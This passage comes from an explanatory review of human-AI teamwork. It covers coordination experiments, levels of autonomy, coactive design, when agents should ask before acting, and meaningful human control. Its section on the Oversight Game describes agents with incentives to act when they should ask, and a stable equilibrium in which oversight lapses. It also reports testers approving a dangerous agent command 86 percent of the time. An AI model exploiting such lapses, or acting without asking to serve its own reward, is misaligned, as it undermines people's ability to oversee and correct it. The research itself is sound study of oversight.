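The researchers trained their own agent in stages instead. In their version of the game, two cooks must agree on one of three salads without speaking, and each must supply one of the ingredients. The researchers first trained a set of followers with simple partners that each made only one kind of salad. The followers learned to wait and see which salad their partner was making. The researchers then stopped the followers from learning further and trained the final agent with them. Because its partners tended to wait, this agent learned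 to pick a salad early and let the other cook join in.

Each of 25 people then played ten games with this agent and ten with PACE, the strongest existing method. They delivered the salad in 79.6 percent of games with the new agent and 52.0 percent with PACE. Success with the new agent rose over each run of five games, while success with PACE stayed flat. The players also rated the new agent as clearly more adaptive, even though it had learned to lead.

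In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Their agent trained in randomly generated kitchens with partners at early, middle and late stages of their own training. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which is hard without anticipating the partner's next move. The researchers then had 73 people play short games with this agent and five others in two kitchens the new agent had never seen. It scored highest, even though four of the others had trained in those kitchens, and the players found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

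The agent had learned to estimate its partner's skill. With a well-trained simulated partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to add another. With a poorly trained one, it was more likely to finish a soup in the other pot, so that at least one got cooked. Its estimates of the human players' skill loosely matched the experience they reported. Zhang and colleagues caution that it tracks broad skill and does not predict what a particular person is about to attempt.

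Progress in Hanabi is harder to judge because the main recent test uses simulated people. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained these simulated players on more than 100,000 two-player games from a site for enthusiasts. A self-play agent averaged 10.16 points when paired with them. The best method used no human games and scored 21.04, close to the 22.76 the simulated players scored with each other.

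The language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when its instructions described the enthusiasts' conventions, and at least half of its two-player games ended with no points. In three-player games it averaged 14.62, higher than every specialised method tested under the same limits. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025 and is far behind current models. Its scores show that a general model could be given the conventions and still apply them badly, but they are weak evidence of how a model of late 2026 would play.

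### Shared mental models

Unlike the stubborn agents, the better ones have a rough picture of their partner, which psychologists call a mental model. The National Academies describe it as a team member's organised information about the current situation and how it is likely to develop. When the members' models agree, each can work out what the others will need without being told.

Some of this knowledge concerns the task and some concerns the team. In the outage at the online shop, the team needed to know that the new release had changed the customer database, which is knowledge of the task, and that the agent would wait for approval before running a command, which is knowledge of the team. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a Microsoft Research study, that teammates' mental models need not be identical. A biologist and a statistician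 can work together well while knowing quite different things, as long as each knows what to ask the other.

Researchers often study human teams by asking each member how closely various parts of the work are related and then comparing the answers. With a machine, they can instead test how well it predicts its partner's actions. Carroll and colleagues compared each agent's assumptions about its partner with what people did, and found that the self-play agent's assumptions were inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately in games that went well. That doesn't prove that good prediction caused the high scores, since skilled players may be easier to predict.

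A third approach infers people's plans from their behaviour. Lindley and colleagues cite Seo and colleagues (2021), who used the actions of a simulated healthcare team to calculate the probability that its members had different plans in mind. This approach requires a complete description of the task beforehand, which is rarely available for office work or a repair in the middle of the night.

Questionnaires are easier to use, but they measure how the teamwork seems to the person. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents scales for how cooperative a partner seems and how much the work feels like teamwork. Its data come from 409 participants, 94 of whom played Hanabi with another person and with two artificial agents. A person can feel that an agent understands the plan when it doesn't, which is more dangerous than the reverse because nobody thinks to check. Lindley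 and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 88 studies of people's mental models of AI. In it, Sanchez and colleagues found that researchers define and measure these models in very different ways, and warned that measuring them may influence what people report.

### How today's agents measure up

The agents in these games could not talk, but an agent built on a language model can explain plans, ask questions and follow instructions, so it starts with abilities that Klein's group did not expect.

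| What a partner has to do | Requirement it serves | Language-model agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change course when told to | Directability | Mostly met, if someone is watching |
| State its intentions | Predictability | Partly met |
| Negotiate goals | Agreement | Partly met, where people build it into the work |
| Say when it is near its limit | Agreement | Unmet, on thin evidence |
| Interpret a partner's signals | Common ground | Partly met |
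| Manage attention | Common ground | Unmet |
| Remember across weeks | Common ground | Partly met |

Much of the evidence comes from Lindley and colleagues, who followed three groups during 2026: a scientific team that analyses biological data, a machine-learning research team, and their own team, which shares a store of goals, documents and transcripts with its agents. These small studies of office work can show how coordination breaks down, but not how often it does.

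**Changing course.** The engineer in the outage redirected the agent with one sentence. Lindley and colleagues cite Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026), who describe four ways people oversee coding agents: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring its work and reviewing it afterward. People can therefore direct an agent at almost any stage. But the developer whose site went down for 33 minutes would have needed to step in before the agent changed the settings.

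**Stating intentions.** Agents readily announce a plan or show a command before they run it, but they mention the assumptions behind the plan inconsistently, according to research from 2025 and 2026 that Lindley and colleagues review. The agent in the outage said it intended to restore the old version of the payment service. The engineer also needed to know that this would work only if the database had stayed the same, but the agent didn't mention it.

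**Negotiating goals.** The scientific team had its agent ask structured questions, one at a time, before it began an analysis. The members often answered together, and one question once drew different answers from three people who had not known they disagreed. The questions helped the members agree on a goal, but the team had designed the procedure and the people did the negotiating. Without such a procedure, language models tend to skip this step. Lindley and colleagues cite Shaikh and colleagues (2024), who found that models clarify and acknowledge less than people do in conversation and appear to presume common ground.

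**Saying when a limit is near.** In real use, coding agents sometimes stop to ask what someone wants, but that is different from warning that the work is getting too hard. Lindley and colleagues list conveying an agent's capabilities among the unsolved problems. When members of the scientific team passed on analyses that an agent had written, it was rarely clear who needed to check what, or why. In the September 2026 survey, workers at Microsoft said they wanted to see an AI's uncertainty, which suggests they don't see enough of it now. None of this directly measures how often agents give such warnings, so this verdict is the least certain of the seven.

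**Interpreting signals.** AI models seldom have trouble with explicit requests, but they can struggle with hints, as DeepSeek-R1's scores in the card game Hanabi showed in 2025. The research that Lindley and colleagues review also found that a model may clear up an ambiguous phrase but miss that its partner has a different task in mind. The work can then come out wrong even though the conversation went smoothly.

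**Managing attention.** The scientific team kept its notes, definitions and earlier work in a shared store that people and agents could both read. The store did not highlight changes, people did not always check it for updates, and the agents did not reliably bring up earlier work when it became relevant. As with the brigade commander, everyone had access to the information, but nobody knew who had seen it. On the machine-learning team, agents made the problem worse by adding so much code and analysis that no one person understood all of it.

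**Remembering across weeks.** Agents can now store enough of a team's records, but the goals in those records can go out of date. After about seven months, the Microsoft researchers' own collection held 186 meeting transcripts, along with written goals that their agents consulted first. Those goals often stayed the same while the team changed its thinking in meetings and conversations, so an agent could follow its instructions and still work toward something the team no longer wanted. Storing more material doesn't necessarily help. Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), whom Lindley and colleagues cite, found that background files written for agents raised the cost of running the agents and did not generally improve their success.

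People also forget things and lose their shared understanding of a goal. Members of the machine-learning team often believed they were pursuing the same objective when they understood it differently, and they found out at the next meeting. People correct these misunderstandings through habits such as meetings, in which the agents mostly take no part. Lindley and colleagues recommend checking that everyone still agrees at points where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as before an action that is hard to reverse or when one person hands work to another. Checking constantly would use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

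### Can an agent be both adaptable and predictable?

The game experiments suggest that the irony Klein's group noticed is real but avoidable. Two partners who keep adjusting to each other may never settle on a shared way of working, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Biswas and colleagues make this point more formally, and their agent avoided the problem by committing early, which gave the other player something stable to adapt to. SmartBot was easy to read simply because its rules never changed.

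People found the agents of Biswas and of Zhang more adaptable and better to play with, which seems to contradict the worry from 2004, but the games lasted only minutes. Players had no time to form expectations that a later change in the agent could upset. Someone who works with an agent for months has time to form them, and is exposed to the changes between sessions that Lou and colleagues describe. The experiments haven't tested this long-term use, which is the case that matters most at work.

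Plain language removes part of the difficulty. Players in Hanabi have to guess at a private code because the rules forbid them to discuss it, but an agent that could talk could explain it in one sentence. An agent can also announce that it has changed its approach, and a person can ask why. This is much easier than learning a partner's habits by trial and error.

Being able to talk to an AI agent does not remove all the difficulty of working with it. An announcement helps people predict an agent only if the agent follows through, and a fluent explanation sounds equally convincing whether or not it describes what the agent will do. Lindley and colleagues also cite research by Sharma and colleagues (2026) showing that users give AI models little feedback, and that much of it is poor. Lindley and colleagues conclude that being able to talk to an agent does not by itself establish or repair understanding.

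A more dependable suggestion from Klein's group was to set explicit limits on what an agent may do and let people change them as the work goes on. The engineer in the outage could let the agent search the logs in any order but forbid it to touch the customer database without approval. The engineer would then not need to predict each step of the search, provided that something other than the agent enforced the database rule.

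## Granting autonomy by degrees

Graded autonomy is freedom to act that people set in degrees, by task, stage of work or circumstance, and can raise or lower later. For example, an engineer might let an agent search freely but require approval before it changes anything. Engineers have numbered these degrees since 1978.

### Ten levels for a single decision

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published a study of underwater robots that people operate from a distance. By their own account, they did not know how to build a machine that could do such work by itself. In the meantime, they proposed supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, monitors it and steps in when needed. They also proposed a scale of ten designs, running from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything.

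Their table filled three pages, and most later writers use a shortened list. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints that list to criticise it. To see how the list works, suppose the owner of a small furniture shop gives an AI agent access to the shop's inbox, and a customer writes that a table has arrived with a cracked leg.

| Level | What the computer does | With the customer's complaint |
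|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The owner reads and answers the message |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The agent lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shortlists a refund and a replacement |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends a replacement |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It sends the offer once the owner agrees |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto | It sends the offer in ten minutes unless the owner stops it |
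| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the offer and tells the owner |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It sends the offer, and the owner can ask what it did |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It sends the offer and mentions it only if it thinks the owner should know |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It sends the offer and never reports |

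At level 5 the owner is in the loop, at level 6 on the loop, and from level 7 upward out of the loop. The step from 5 to 6 matters a great deal in practice because it changes what the agent does when the owner doesn't respond. If the owner is asleep, the level 5 agent waits until morning, while the level 6 agent sends the offer after ten minutes.

Lists of this kind spread well beyond robotics. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's design standard, includes levels of automation from high to low. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces the levels of driving automation used by carmakers and regulators back to Sheridan and Verplank.

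### A level for each stage

An agent that handles email does several things before it sends anything, and the owner may want to give it more freedom in some than in others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer then sets a level of automation for each stage.

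| Stage | What the agent does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Opens every message and looks up the order; the owner can ask what it looked at | 8 |
| Analysing it | Sorts messages into complaints, delivery questions and junk, and shows the owner the labels | 7 |
| Deciding | Recommends one response to each complaint | 4 |
| Acting | Sends the reply and pays any refund after the owner approves | 5 |

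For delivery questions, the owner could raise the last two stages to 7, since a wrong delivery date is easy to correct. The agent's settings would then vary by kind of message as well as by stage.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the levels first by their effect on people. A level is bad if it overloads the person, leaves them unaware of what is happening, encourages them to stop checking or lets their skills decay. Designers should then consider how reliable the machine is and how serious its mistakes would be. Like Dekker and Woods two years later, they held that automation changes the work left to people. For instance, an owner who no longer opens the mail will be slower to notice that five customers this month have complained about the same table leg.

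### What a single number hides

Johnson and colleagues, several of whom had helped write the ten challenges of 2004, think that levels are the wrong starting point for designing a team. They object partly because later researchers applied Sheridan and Verplank's table to whole missions and teams, although its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels.

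"Autonomy" also has two meanings that a single score can't distinguish. It can mean self-sufficiency, as in a Roomba that vacuums a room without help, or self-direction, which is freedom from outside control. An agent that can do every part of the work, but does each part only when told to, is fully self-sufficient and not at all self-directed. A score of 5 or 6 out of 10 describes neither fact.

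A higher level also doesn't reliably give the agent more power. An agent that only lists options, rather than choosing one, has still made much of the decision if it filters the list and the owner has no other way to learn what the options were. In the shop, requiring the owner's approval before the agent acts doesn't help with a complaint that the agent has sorted into junk, because the owner never gets a recommendation to approve. Levels 7 to 9 all let the agent act freely and differ only in what the owner hears about it afterward.

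The main objection for teams is that a level describes the machine but not what each party needs from the other. Johnson and colleagues noticed that in one entry in the original table, the computer announces its choice in time for the person to stop it, yet the table's list of human functions includes no way to do so. They also considered a small change, in which the computer no longer waits for a request before it chooses. This looks like progress toward autonomy on the scale, but the person loses a chance to steer the choice and can no longer see the alternatives.

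Engineers who write specifications have run into the same problem. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 standards, reports and papers. They considered organising them by levels of autonomy but chose another framework, because levels describe ways of collaborating without stating anything concrete that a builder must provide. Yet one of their examples has a person setting a robot's automation level. The scale seems better suited to that use, telling a machine what it may do at a particular step, than to working out what the team needs.

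### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) proposes an alternative that starts from interdependence. It distinguishes hard dependencies, which must be met for the joint work to happen, from soft ones, which only make it go better. A robot that can lift 50 pounds has a hard dependency on a helper when the load weighs 60. A colleague who mentions that it has started to rain is meeting a soft one. Johnson and colleagues suspect that meeting soft dependencies often distinguishes great teams from good ones.

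Meeting one dependency can create another. A blind person who gets a guide dog for help with navigation then needs to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a shop owner who hands the inbox to an agent needs a way to tell it what a customer agreed to by phone.

The designer uses a table to work out, for each dependency they decide to support, what the partners must be able to observe about each other, whether they can predict each other, and how they can direct each other. The designer breaks the job into subtasks, names a performer for each, and rates that performer as able to do it, able but not fully reliable, able only in part, or unable. They then rate what every other team member could add. Johnson and colleagues use colours for the ratings; the version below uses words and covers the cracked table leg.

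| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can support it | What they must observe | Who can direct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the complaint to an order | Agent, reliably | Owner, if the customer gave no order number | Owner sees the order the agent picked | Owner can pick another |
| Judge the damage from a photo | Agent, not always reliably | Owner, who knows how the table is built | Owner sees the photo beside the agent's verdict | Owner can overrule it; agent can have the customer send a second photo |
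| Choose a refund or a replacement | Agent, in part: it doesn't know that the maker has dropped this table | Owner, who has to supply that fact | Agent sees the owner's stock notes; owner sees the options the agent rejected | Owner can change the choice or the policy behind it |
| Pay the refund | Agent, reliably | Owner, by checking the amount | Owner sees the amount and the account before payment | Owner can block it |

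The third row contains a hard dependency. An owner who had simply set the agent to level 5 would reject the replacement it proposed and keep rejecting replacements for that table, because an approval button doesn't give the agent the missing fact. The table points to a simple remedy, a page of stock notes that the agent reads before it decides.

The method also requires the designer to fill in the table again with the roles reversed. If the owner chooses the response, the agent can still help by looking up how the shop handled similar complaints. That arrangement might be better, and a designer who only asked how far to automate the decision probably wouldn't think of it.

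Johnson and colleagues applied the method in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response robotics competition in which 26 teams attempted three tasks. A competition can show that a method is workable, but not how much of a team's result came from the method and how much from its programmers' skill. The table also requires someone to know the subtasks and the machine's reliability in advance. That is reasonable for a robot that has to walk, drive and attach a hose. But a general agent will receive requests that nobody listed, and a model update may change its ratings overnight, so the shop would need to revise its table regularly.

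### Scales for AI agents

Researchers have nevertheless kept proposing levels of autonomy, now for agents built on language models. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, sorts them by whether they measure how the agent performs its task, the role it takes, or the role left to the user.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington classify an agent's autonomy by the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as the developer's decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy than one that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback, even though the calculator agent can do less.

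| Level | User's role | With the shop's inbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner answers the mail and calls on the agent for a summary or a draft |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the messages, and the owner can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the owner about preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the owner only in cases that someone specified as risky |
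| 5 | Observer | The owner can only watch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate that an agent's capability need not determine its level of autonomy by keeping the model, tools and request the same at each level. In their example, a user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and does the data analysis, and the two can work at the same time. At level 3, the user can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over the work or edit it directly.

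They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that requires a lot of expertise, and levels 1 and 2 for people learning a skill. Someone learning a language may want to write a sentence themselves even though the agent could write it. This reason to withhold autonomy doesn't depend on the agent making mistakes, so it will remain however good the agent becomes.

The TrustX framework adopts these five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Other scales use the same words for different things. Level 2 of the scale by Morris and colleagues (2023), as *Defining AI Agents* reproduces it, is "AI as a consultant", where the AI contributes only when someone calls on it. At level 3 of Feng's scale, the user is the consultant and the agent does most of the work. A buyer told that a product works "in consultant mode" therefore needs to know whether the consultant is the AI or the user.

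The Human Agency Scale of Shao and colleagues (2025) also has five steps, from an AI that handles a task alone to one that cannot function without continuous human involvement. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) uses it to classify conversations between people and AI. Most of the scale's categories describe how much human input the AI needs rather than how much freedom it has. An agent could be capable of answering every complaint unaided and still have to wait for the owner each time. The middle category, equal partnership, also includes an outcome, that the pair outperforms either alone. But a pair can share control equally and still do worse than the AI would by itself.

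All these scales rate a whole task or conversation, so the old objection applies to them even more strongly than to Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An agent at level 4 may take two hundred steps and stop at only two of them. The choice of those two steps matters a great deal, but the level doesn't specify it.

### When an agent should ask

*Toward Collaborative AI* (Rathnayake, 2026) reviewed agents in six fields, including software, health care and finance. In all six, the agents could carry out tasks competently but often struggled to determine when to act, when to pause and when to involve a person.

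A simple calculation gives a first answer. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's intended action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes through, *q* the chance that the person catches the error when asked, and *c* the cost of interrupting. If the agent acts without asking, the loss averages *pL* over many such cases. If it asks, the person catches a share *q* of the errors, so the average loss falls to *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, but the interruption adds *c*. Asking is cheaper when

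*p*(1 − *q*)*L* + *c* < *pL*, which simplifies to *pqL* > *c*.

Suppose the shop's agent gets 2 percent of its refunds wrong, the owner catches 70 percent of the errors when asked, and each interruption costs 5 dollars of the owner's time. The agent should ask whenever the possible loss exceeds 5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.7), or about 357 dollars. It would refund 200 dollars for a lamp without asking, but check with the owner before refunding 900 dollars for a dining table.

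If the owner has approved forty messages since breakfast and now catches only 10 percent of the errors, the threshold rises to 2,500 dollars, and the agent should no longer ask about the dining table. The arithmetic supports this, even though it seems perverse for the agent to gain freedom because its supervisor has stopped paying attention. The unchecked refund carries an average loss of 18 dollars. A tired check reduces that to 16.20 but costs 5, for a total of 21.20, while an attentive check brings the total down to 10.40. The owner should therefore see fewer requests and read them properly. If that is impossible, someone has to make the refunds safer in another way, such as by limiting their size.

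An agent that makes fewer errors also asks its owner less often. If the error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.1 percent and the owner is attentive, the threshold for asking rises to about 7,100 dollars.

The rule leaves out a lot, starting with how the agent should estimate *p*. If it estimates its error rate at 2 percent and the true rate is 10 percent, it will ask only about decisions over 357 dollars when it should ask about any over 71 dollars. An agent is most likely to misjudge *p* in unfamiliar cases, where asking would help most.

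The rule treats *q* as fixed, although it depends on how often the agent asks. Each question makes people a little less careful about the next approval, which is part of the problem of keeping people in control. So an agent that weighs every question separately will ask too many. The cost *c* varies too. Five dollars may be right at eleven in the morning, but at three in the morning, with the checkout page down, waiting for an answer could cost more than the error. Johnson and colleagues describe a robot by Fong (2001) that would ask its operator whether the objects ahead were rocks, or whether it could drive through, and decide for itself if no answer came in time. Letting an agent decide this way is acceptable when the risk is a delay, but dangerous when the decision involves a payment.

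People also reject correct actions. If *r* is the chance that the owner blocks a good reply and *B* is the resulting loss, the condition becomes *pqL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*rB*. Since 98 percent of the agent's actions are good, even a small *r* can matter.

Averages are a poor guide to losses the shop could not survive. Under the rule, a 2 percent chance of losing 50,000 dollars counts the same as a certain loss of 1,000, but an owner with 30,000 dollars in the bank would want to hear about the first. Some harms are also hard to value in dollars. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, the customer whose address was shared bears the loss, not the owner or the agent.

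Finally, the rule covers one action at a time, while an agent repeats its mistakes. A 20-dollar refund is far below the threshold, but an agent that has misread the returns policy may make the same wrong refund 300 times, putting 6,000 dollars at stake. One question about the policy then has an expected benefit of 84 dollars and costs 5. Agents should therefore ask more readily about the rules they are going to apply than about single cases.

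### The oversight game

The calculation also assumes that the agent's objective matches the owner's. An agent rewarded for clearing the inbox has an incentive to act when it should ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies the conditions both sides' incentives must meet before a person can safely let the agent choose whether to act or ask.

In this model, an agent that is not retrained proposes an action at every step. A control layer around it chooses "play", which carries out the action, or "ask". At the same time, without seeing that choice, the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the person oversees, the person can keep the action, replace it or shut the system down. In the other three combinations, the proposed action goes ahead.

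So the person cannot override an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati left out the override to represent settings where forcing a stop would cost too much or come too late, and to isolate the agent's own incentives to defer. The shop is different because its payment system can refuse any refund above a limit unless the owner enters a code, whatever the agent does.

The main result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the game has a potential function, a single score Φ. When either side alone changes its behaviour, its expected total reward changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Each side's total is then Φ plus a remainder that only the other side can affect. The second assumption, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden, is that the person's remainder does not fall when the agent acts instead of asking. This excludes people who benefit from the questions themselves, such as a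 new shop assistant who learns the trade by answering them.

Now suppose that in some situation the agent switches from asking to acting and does at least as well as before. The person's behaviour has not changed, so neither has the agent's remainder, and Φ cannot have fallen. The person's total changes by the change in Φ plus the change in the person's remainder *U*, and neither of these is negative:

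ΔV(agent) = ΔΦ ≥ 0, so ΔV(person) = ΔΦ + ΔU(person) ≥ 0.

When the agent gains by taking more freedom, in other words, the person does not lose by it.

The proof is short because the assumptions already come close to implying the result. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both sides the same reward, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the guarantee is then straightforward, since whatever helps one helps the other by definition. They present the assumptions as a specification for designers and do not suppose that existing agents meet them. They also calculate that if each side's reward can differ from a common one by up to κ at every step, the person may lose as much as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. With γ at 0.99, the value in their first experiment, the bound is 400κ, so small disagreements could add up to a serious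 loss.

The shared reward that Overman and Bayati recommend subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and a small one for each question and each act of oversight. For a single decision, this leads back to *pqL* > *c*, where *L* is the large penalty and *c* is the sum of the two small ones. For a long series of decisions, they prove that if any completely safe way of working together exists, one of the safe ways needs the least oversight, and neither side acting alone can reduce the small penalties under that arrangement without making it unsafe.

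That theorem compares only safe arrangements, but the game also has a stable careless one, in which the agent always plays and the person always trusts. If only the agent changes and starts to ask, the person approves everything, so asking takes effort and prevents nothing. If only the person changes and starts to oversee, the agent never asks, so the attention is wasted. Neither side has a reason to change first, however large the penalty for an unsafe action. A similar situation arises when people stop reading an agent's approval requests because few of them are useful.

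A later version of the game makes this trap easier to escape. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the person and the agent each know something the other doesn't, and oversight burdens the person only when the agent has asked for it. The person can therefore stay ready to check while the agent acts alone, and the agent has a reason to ask when the risk is high.

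Overman and Bayati's players did find the safe arrangement. In the first experiment, an agent learned the quickest route across a 10-by-12 grid, and the researchers then put lava in three places along it. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but did not know where the goal was, and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Both sides began by intervening about half the time. By the end of training they intervened 28.2 percent of the time, near the lava, and the agent reached the goal without touching the lava. An overseer who knows less than the agent can therefore still be useful, as long as the overseer can recognise danger.

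The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks with instructions that left out something important. In one, a user wants guests to have access to a smart lock but does not make clear which guests or for how long. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one as the agent and the other as the person overseeing it. The pair learned to ask and oversee at most of the risky steps and to leave the routine ones alone. However, no people took part, and the researchers built the tasks so that a step was always safe if the agent asked and the overseer looked, which amounts to setting *q* to 1 in the earlier calculation.

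## What it takes for people to stay in control

In Overman and Bayati's office and household tasks, a risky step was always safe once the agent asked and the overseer checked it. People are much less dependable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused requests from the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers approved it 86 percent of the time.

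All of them could have refused, so formally they were in control. To be in control in practice, a person also has to know what the system is doing, be able to judge whether it is right, have the time and means to change it, and be answerable for the result. The engineer in the outage met all these conditions. The engineer could see the command on the screen, remembered the database change, had time to decide because the agent waited, and would have to explain the lost sales in the morning.

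To stay in control, people need to understand what they are approving, have the time and means to intervene, and be responsible for the result. If one of these is missing, the others lose much of their value. A shop owner approving the fortieth message of the day can refuse it but no longer knows what it says. A guard with two seconds per visitor may understand the face-recognition system well but have no time to use that knowledge. Someone who expects no blame for approving a bad refund has little reason to read the request.

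The National Academies quote a definition of meaningful human control as the ability to make "timely, informed choices" that influence an AI system. This definition requires people to have knowledge, time and means, but it doesn't require that anyone be answerable for what the system does, which philosophers have treated as a major part of meaningful control.

### Tracking and tracing

In the debate on autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners accepted the principle of "meaningful human control" before anyone had worked out what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based a definition on philosophical work about when people are responsible for their actions. In that work, an agoraphobic person who sees a stranger in trouble outside may recognise a good reason to help but be unable to go out. A brainwashed person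 acts for reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person who acts through a machine can lose control in similar ways, and they propose a condition to guard against each.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Whether a system does this depends on what it would have done if things had been different. One image classifier reliably separated photographs of wolves and huskies, but it relied on the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

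Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

A ship's missile defences can meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of the Falklands War, a British system classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because it was a French type, although Argentina had fired it. Suppose the captain knew that the system classified missiles by type, used it because the ship had nothing better, and accepted responsibility for that choice. The captain's knowledge and acceptance of responsibility would satisfy tracing, but tracking would fail because the captain wanted to stop enemy missiles, whoever had made them.

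Now suppose a better system can distinguish enemy missiles from friendly ones. Its programmers know its limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the system because they have too little training. Even if the system fires at the right missiles for years, tracing still fails, because nobody both understands it and accepts responsibility for its use.

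Neither condition requires a person to be present when the system acts. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that an operator decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think proper planning before launch is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance, but they doubt that commanders are ready to do so. A general would have to know, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the staff can switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

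Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack controls it, and is guilty because of that control. Designers can sometimes improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might be acceptable in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

The account of meaningful human control leaves a lot to settle case by case, including whose reasons count and how responsive a system must be. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) criticizes protocols based on this account for setting no threshold for how much training or understanding an operator needs. *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, by Chiou and Lee, argues that tracking and tracing don't fully address what happens between a person and a machine from moment to moment. Chiou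 and Lee want machines to be "responsive", for instance by noticing that their partner has missed a signal and pointing it out. Their test for responsiveness was still under development, so it isn't yet known whether responsive machines leave people with more control.

### Why better machines may weaken control

Bainbridge made the main argument about factories and power plants in 1983. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, gave it a general form and called it the automation conundrum. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

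1. A machine is a useful teammate only if it can act without waiting for a person each time.
2. The more it acts alone, the less of the work people do themselves.
3. People who no longer do the work lose skill and situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.
4. Without skill and awareness, people are slow to notice a failure and bad at taking over.
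5. So the better the machine, the weaker the control.

Endsley's version includes reliability as well as autonomy. A machine that fails only once a year doesn't keep its supervisor alert and practised at taking over the way one that fails every hour does.

Where people want speed or volume, AI needs autonomy to be useful. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions when an automated check replaces most approval requests. Among business customers who adopted this mode, its users completed about 25 percent more code changes, although keen users may already have been more productive. But a system that gives a doctor a second opinion can be useful without the power to act.

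**Autonomy takes people out of the work further than the designers intended.** Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules would allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

**People lose awareness.** Bainbridge cites experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Awareness also takes time to build. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over from a machine in an emergency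 doesn't have that time.

People supervising a machine can be looking at a hazard and still fail to step in. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which 76 drivers supervised a very reliable semi-autonomous car on a test track for half an hour. Almost 30 percent of them then let the car hit an object on the road. Those who crashed were looking at the object but apparently expected the car to deal with it.

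Cases like this are examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Straits Times also describes students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. In February 2026, two academics at the Wharton business school proposed the term "cognitive surrender" for simply adopting an AI's judgment as one's own.

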